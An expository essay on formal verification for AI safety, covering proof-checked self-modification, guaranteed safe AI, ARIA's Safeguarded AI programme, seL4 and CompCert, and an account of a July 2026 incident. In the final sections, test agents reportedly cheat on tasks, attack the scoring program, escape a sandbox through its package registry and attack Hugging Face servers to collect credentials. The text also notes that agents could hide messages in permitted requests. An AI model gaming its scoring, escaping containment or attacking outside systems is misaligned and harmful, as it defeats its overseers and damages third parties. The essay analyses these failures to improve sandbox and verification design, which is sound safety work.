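A system that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the new version is safe avoids this result. Suppose its $\Phi$ spends a fixed time searching for a new version and a proof in $T$ that it is safe, and keeps the old version if the search fails. If safety is a Pi-1 claim and $T$ is consistent, every safe version has a safe successor. The theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a safe program with an unsafe successor. This system can keep changing what it computes, so it is also a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification.

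He concedes that the theorem doesn't apply if $\Phi$ permits only a restricted set of changes, though he says this restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He is more sceptical about requiring a proof for each change. In his view, this only stops a new version from acting before anyone has checked it, because the repeated checks aren't guaranteed to be correct in general. But a sound checker only needs to reject invalid proofs, not find a proof for every safe version.

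Gumbau Mezquita also argues that certificates for successive versions never together provide a lasting guarantee. That is true if each certificate covers only a single moment or a finite set of tests, but not if it covers everything a version does until it is replaced, as in the induction above.

He raises a similar objection to supervision by another AI system, arguing that a supervisor able to evaluate a general system must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be a small program that always halts and never changes, however complex the system is.

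The drawback is that the checker rejects some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show this with a candidate that, like the programs built to defeat the gatekeeper, performs well if and only if the checker rejects it. A sound checker must reject it and so miss an improvement. They prove that the problem remains even if the checker only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals.

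Moser and colleagues show that a checker can find improvements reliably if it measures performance over a limited number of steps and considers a limited number of proposals. But they also construct a series of updates, each of which raises this limited score while lowering true performance. For example, each new version could pass one more test within the limit and fail two more beyond it. A valid proof that a version never performs a forbidden action covers every step, so if every version in a series has such a proof, none of them will perform that action.

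## Guaranteed safe AI and the July 2026 sandbox escape

A proof that a program never performs a forbidden action covers only the program, but the harms people fear most from AI happen outside it, for example in a hospital or on somebody else's computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending such proofs to a system's surroundings. Dalrymple's co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Alessandro Abate, whose neural certificates were discussed earlier.

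### World model, specification and verifier

A *guaranteed safe* AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

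The cruise-control proof already has this structure. Its world model is the motion of the two cars, its specification is that the gap stays above 0, and KeYmaera X and Mosaic together are the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for systems that deal with people, economies and ecosystems. They use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, to mean the most important requirements of any type, so a safety specification could include a response property.

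The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to overestimate what could happen. The verifier can't check this requirement, because it works only from the model.

Each component can be more or less rigorous, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Component | Levels | A lower level | A higher level | Top level |
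|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 to 5 | 1: a trained simulator whose workings are opaque | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0 to 7 | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
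| Verifier | 0 to 10 | 2: a standard set of tests | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers a verifier of at least Level 8 necessary for strong guarantees. However, its definition of "guaranteed safe" also accepts an estimate that would converge to a correct bound with unlimited computing time. A system can therefore meet the definition without a proof, and its estimate may still be far off when the system goes into use.

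A single system can combine different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of its users. But a Level 9 proof based on a Level 1 simulator only establishes how the AI system behaves in the simulator. The grading of world models is also somewhat unclear. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. But Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model follows from the laws of physics, which engineers usually lack, so Level 3 seems a better fit.

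### The gatekeeper that ARIA planned

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), by the programme's first director, set out a plan for a *gatekeeper*. This gatekeeper would assess a trained AI system together with a model of the place where it will work, unlike the gatekeeper that judges programs from their code alone.

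Existing AI models would do most of the labour. Some would help experts write the world model and the specification, with people reviewing every change. Others would search for proofs, which a formally verified checker would then check. A training loop would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. The system could go into use only with a proof of a claim like this:

$$\forall C \in I \quad \Pr(\text{the run from } C \text{ is unsafe}) \le p.$$

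Here $I$ is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

Dalrymple's example of a specification compares two versions of events. Let $\omega$ stand for one way of settling everything that the model leaves unknown. In simplified notation, the requirement is

$$\Pr_\omega\bigl(\exists v\; H_{\mathrm{AI}}(v,\omega) \wedge \neg H_{\mathrm{nothing}}(v,\omega)\bigr) < 10^{-4},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{AI}}(v,\omega)$ means that person $v$ comes to harm when the AI controller acts, and $H_{\mathrm{nothing}}(v,\omega)$ that $v$ comes to harm when it does nothing. If the controller runs a power grid, people hurt by a blackout that would have happened anyway don't count against it. A controller that never acts satisfies this specification perfectly, just as a car that always brakes never hits the car in front. A separate specification must therefore require the controller to do its job.

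The plan also had a "stretch goal" of compiling each network into a program that computes exactly the function in the proof. This would have dealt with rounding errors, which can make the running network violate a property proved of that function.

The programme was meant to end by showing that an AI system with a proved bound on its risk could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

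### What became of the programme

ARIA changed course before that demonstration took place. Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to tools for writing models and checking proofs.

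ARIA then dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. A further reason, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, was that the plan had wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use an equally capable system without one.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director of *Safeguarded AI*, published a revised plan in May 2026. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to help AI agents produce verified software and hardware on a large scale, and to move on to physical systems as the tools mature.

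The results ARIA had reported by then were preparatory. One team, for example, had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A call for cybersecurity projects closed in July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 to £3 million for a team that attacks them. In December, according to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA still planned to announce the winners in the coming months. So the programme had not yet shown whether a gatekeeper works for a physical system.

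### Proof against any intelligence

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI system much more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI want proofs that extend down to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these parts and their proofs into larger systems. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with ordinary programs, which are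 easier to verify. AI tools could extract these programs from trained networks.

The argument is right about theorems. If a program never opens a file on any input, even a superintelligence can't find an input that makes it do so. But the theorem limits a real machine only as far as the machine matches its mathematical description. An intelligent attacker would look for differences, and a more intelligent one would probably find more. So even if the proof has no errors, the strength of the claim depends on how accurate the world model is.

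Some of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues take from this work are much less ambitious, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted region or after a set time.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics answer that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to physical machines. For instance, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but a broken sensor or an unexpected gust could still have destroyed the rover. Critics therefore expect proofs to cover only rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods, without guaranteeing the behaviour itself.

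The proofs for cars and aircraft show that the time limit isn't always necessary. An invariant can cover unlimited time in even a rough model. The harder problem is that a rough model may leave out something that matters.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model doesn't have to be precise if it is conservative. For example, it can assign each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds for all of them. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but a set that is too large makes the proof impossible. If the model allows other drivers to do anything, one of them may ram a parked car, so no car can be proved safe from collisions.

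They also suggest including doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose that a system provably stays safe for $n$ steps in the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The real system then stays safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000, and it approaches 0 as $n$ grows. A model with a constant chance of error at each step can't support a useful guarantee for unlimited time, even if the proof has no time limit. If the only doubt is whether the model was right from the beginning, a 1% doubt leaves a 99% guarantee however long the system runs. Either way, the estimate of $\varepsilon$ has to come from evidence about the world, which the proof doesn't supply.

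### Complexity and missing data

Critics also argue that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some diseases take years to develop. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone would require a model of anyone who might read it.

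The proposal for a DNA synthesiser that can't make *certain* pathogens avoids this problem because the machine only has to compare each order with a list, much like the filter that blocks listed strings in a language model's answers. The proof can be short, but it doesn't cover new pathogens that aren't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss specifications about harm in general, and the objection applies fully to those.

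They are also optimistic because dangerous AI systems would themselves have to make complicated plans that work reliably, and a world predictable enough for those plans should also be predictable enough for a good world model. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, which is a witness for a Sigma-1 statement, so its model only has to be accurate for the events in that plan. A defender wants to prove that no attack works, which is a Pi-1 statement, so its model has to cover every possible attack.

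Another objection concerns *initial conditions*, the exact state of the world when the system starts. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is poisonous without also knowing what human cells contain. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote and propose to infer the missing facts from data, with a generous allowance for error.

But exact measurements aren't always necessary. The proof for the water tank covers every starting level from 0 to 8, so a rough measurement is enough to show that the proof applies. The objection is strongest where small, unknown differences determine whether the outcome is safe, as with a poison or a new virus.

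Advocates hope that AI will do much of the modelling, whereas critics doubt that it can help in time. AI is well suited to finding proofs because a checker can reject every mistake, but no checker can determine whether a model matches the world. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine closely. She also acknowledges the critics' point that someone who receives a proof needs evidence that it describes the machine in front of them.

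The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a driverless car's test record may become misleading if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Test records also have a statistical weakness, since a car that fails on average once per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million test miles without a failure. These are good reasons to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true. If they are doubtful, the conclusion should be that the system is safe if the model is right.

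### Where verified software has failed

seL4, the core of an operating system, is a well-known example of software with such a conditional guarantee. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows, on every input and for unlimited time. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors.

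In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw that allowed ordinary programs on many Intel processors to read the operating system's memory. seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors. The flaw violated one of the hardware assumptions of the theorem about seL4's C code, but it didn't make the theorem false.

CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy, comes with a proof that a compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. The proof assumes that CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are correct. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover at the time, but none in the verified optimisation stages, where every other compiler they tested had bugs.

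They also found a gap in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler put the number −44,432 in an instruction that only has room for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The description left out this limit, so the proof didn't rule out the instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected it.

In these cases, the verified parts behaved as proved, and the trouble came from hardware, unverified code or an incomplete model. This supports the critics' claim that a proof doesn't cover the whole machine, but it also shows that a proof can remove many ordinary bugs. Ammann reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood long attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. She adds that the effort needed for proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA hopes that AI can reduce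 it.

### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents based on an unreleased model in an isolated environment, or *sandbox*. The agents had to exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in public products. According to Kang and Kim's summary of the published reports, the agents escaped through the sandbox's package registry, a service that supplies software and was the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and collected login credentials.

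According to OpenAI's report, most of the agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Kang and Kim, who also draw on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, add that the agents attacked the scoring program first.

Nobody had proved that the sandbox was secure, so the escape doesn't refute any proof. Kang and Kim use the escape to ask what a proof would have achieved. They describe a sandbox as an execution monitor, which can block only what passes through it. The claim that an agent can never get out therefore becomes the claim that every way out passes through the monitor. A program can check this claim if there are finitely many ways out and someone has listed them all. Otherwise, the claim is another Pi-1 statement that needs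 a proof.

### Four conditions

Suppose there had been an accepted proof that the agents could never leave. For Kang and Kim, the real sandbox would then have been safe only under four conditions:

| Condition | What may happen if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | The accepted "proof" isn't a proof | The kernel bugs in Lean |
| The theory is consistent | A false safety claim has a proof | None known for the standard theories |
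| The definitions are adequate | The theorem is true but isn't about what people mean by safety | A tank whose level can't be negative by definition |
| The model fits the deployed system | The system is safe in the model but not in reality | The July sandbox |

The first two conditions are themselves Pi-1 statements, and many proofs can share the same checker and theory. For the others, people have to judge whether "no escape" in the specification means what they intended and whether the model matches the actual servers. Mathematicians don't face the last condition when they prove a theorem about numbers, because the theorem doesn't depend on a model of a physical system. With a sandbox, an attacker constantly tests whether the model matches the servers.

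According to Kang and Kim, the July sandbox failed this last condition. Its designers thought of the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the installed registry could also send other requests. A proof based on the designers' understanding of the registry would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

### Could someone have written a better model?

One option was to model the registry from its actual code. An attempt to prove that it only fetches packages would then have failed because of the unknown vulnerabilities, and might have revealed them. But this would have meant verifying a large piece of software not designed for proof, and verifying fewer than 9,000 lines of code in seL4 took 20 person-years.

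A cruder model would have been much cheaper. It treats any component without a proof as if the agents might take it over. Call a component *exposed* if this could happen, and apply two rules:

1. The agents' own environment is exposed.
2. If an exposed component can send data to another component, that one is exposed too, unless there is a proof that it does only what it should on every input.

The agents could send data to the registry, which could send data to the internet. Both are therefore exposed, and the proof of "no escape" fails. The designers could have found this out without knowing of any vulnerability, because they only had to know that the registry had an internet connection.

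If they had copied the necessary packages into the registry beforehand and then removed the connection, the exposed components would have been the agents' environment and the registry. This set contains the starting point, the second rule doesn't lead out of it, and the internet isn't in it, so it works like an inductive invariant. However, the agents could no longer have obtained packages that nobody had anticipated.

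If the registry needed its connection to the internet, a small verified program between the two could have let through only certain requests. Dalrymple's leading idea for ARIA's new direction was a component like this, a formally verified firewall for internet connections. Its specification would have to be written carefully, because an agent might hide a message in a permitted request.

A better model was therefore possible, at least for the route the agents took. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the model should also overestimate what the registry could do, so a proof based on the optimistic model would not have met the proposal's standard. But even the cruder model is reliable only if it includes every connection. A forgotten maintenance account or a processor flaw could provide another way out, and the proof would not reveal the omission.

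The specification could also have been too narrow. Even with a proof that no agent reaches the internet, the agents could still exchange messages inside the sandbox. If the designers wanted each agent to work alone, they would also have needed to require that no data passes between agents, and their model would have had to include every service the agents share.

Because no proof can establish that the list of connections is complete, someone has to examine the installed system. ARIA's cybersecurity programme requires teams to state the threats and assumptions behind their proofs, and an outside team then attacks each verified system. These attacks can reveal a missing connection or a mistaken assumption, but the model may still be incomplete even if they find nothing.
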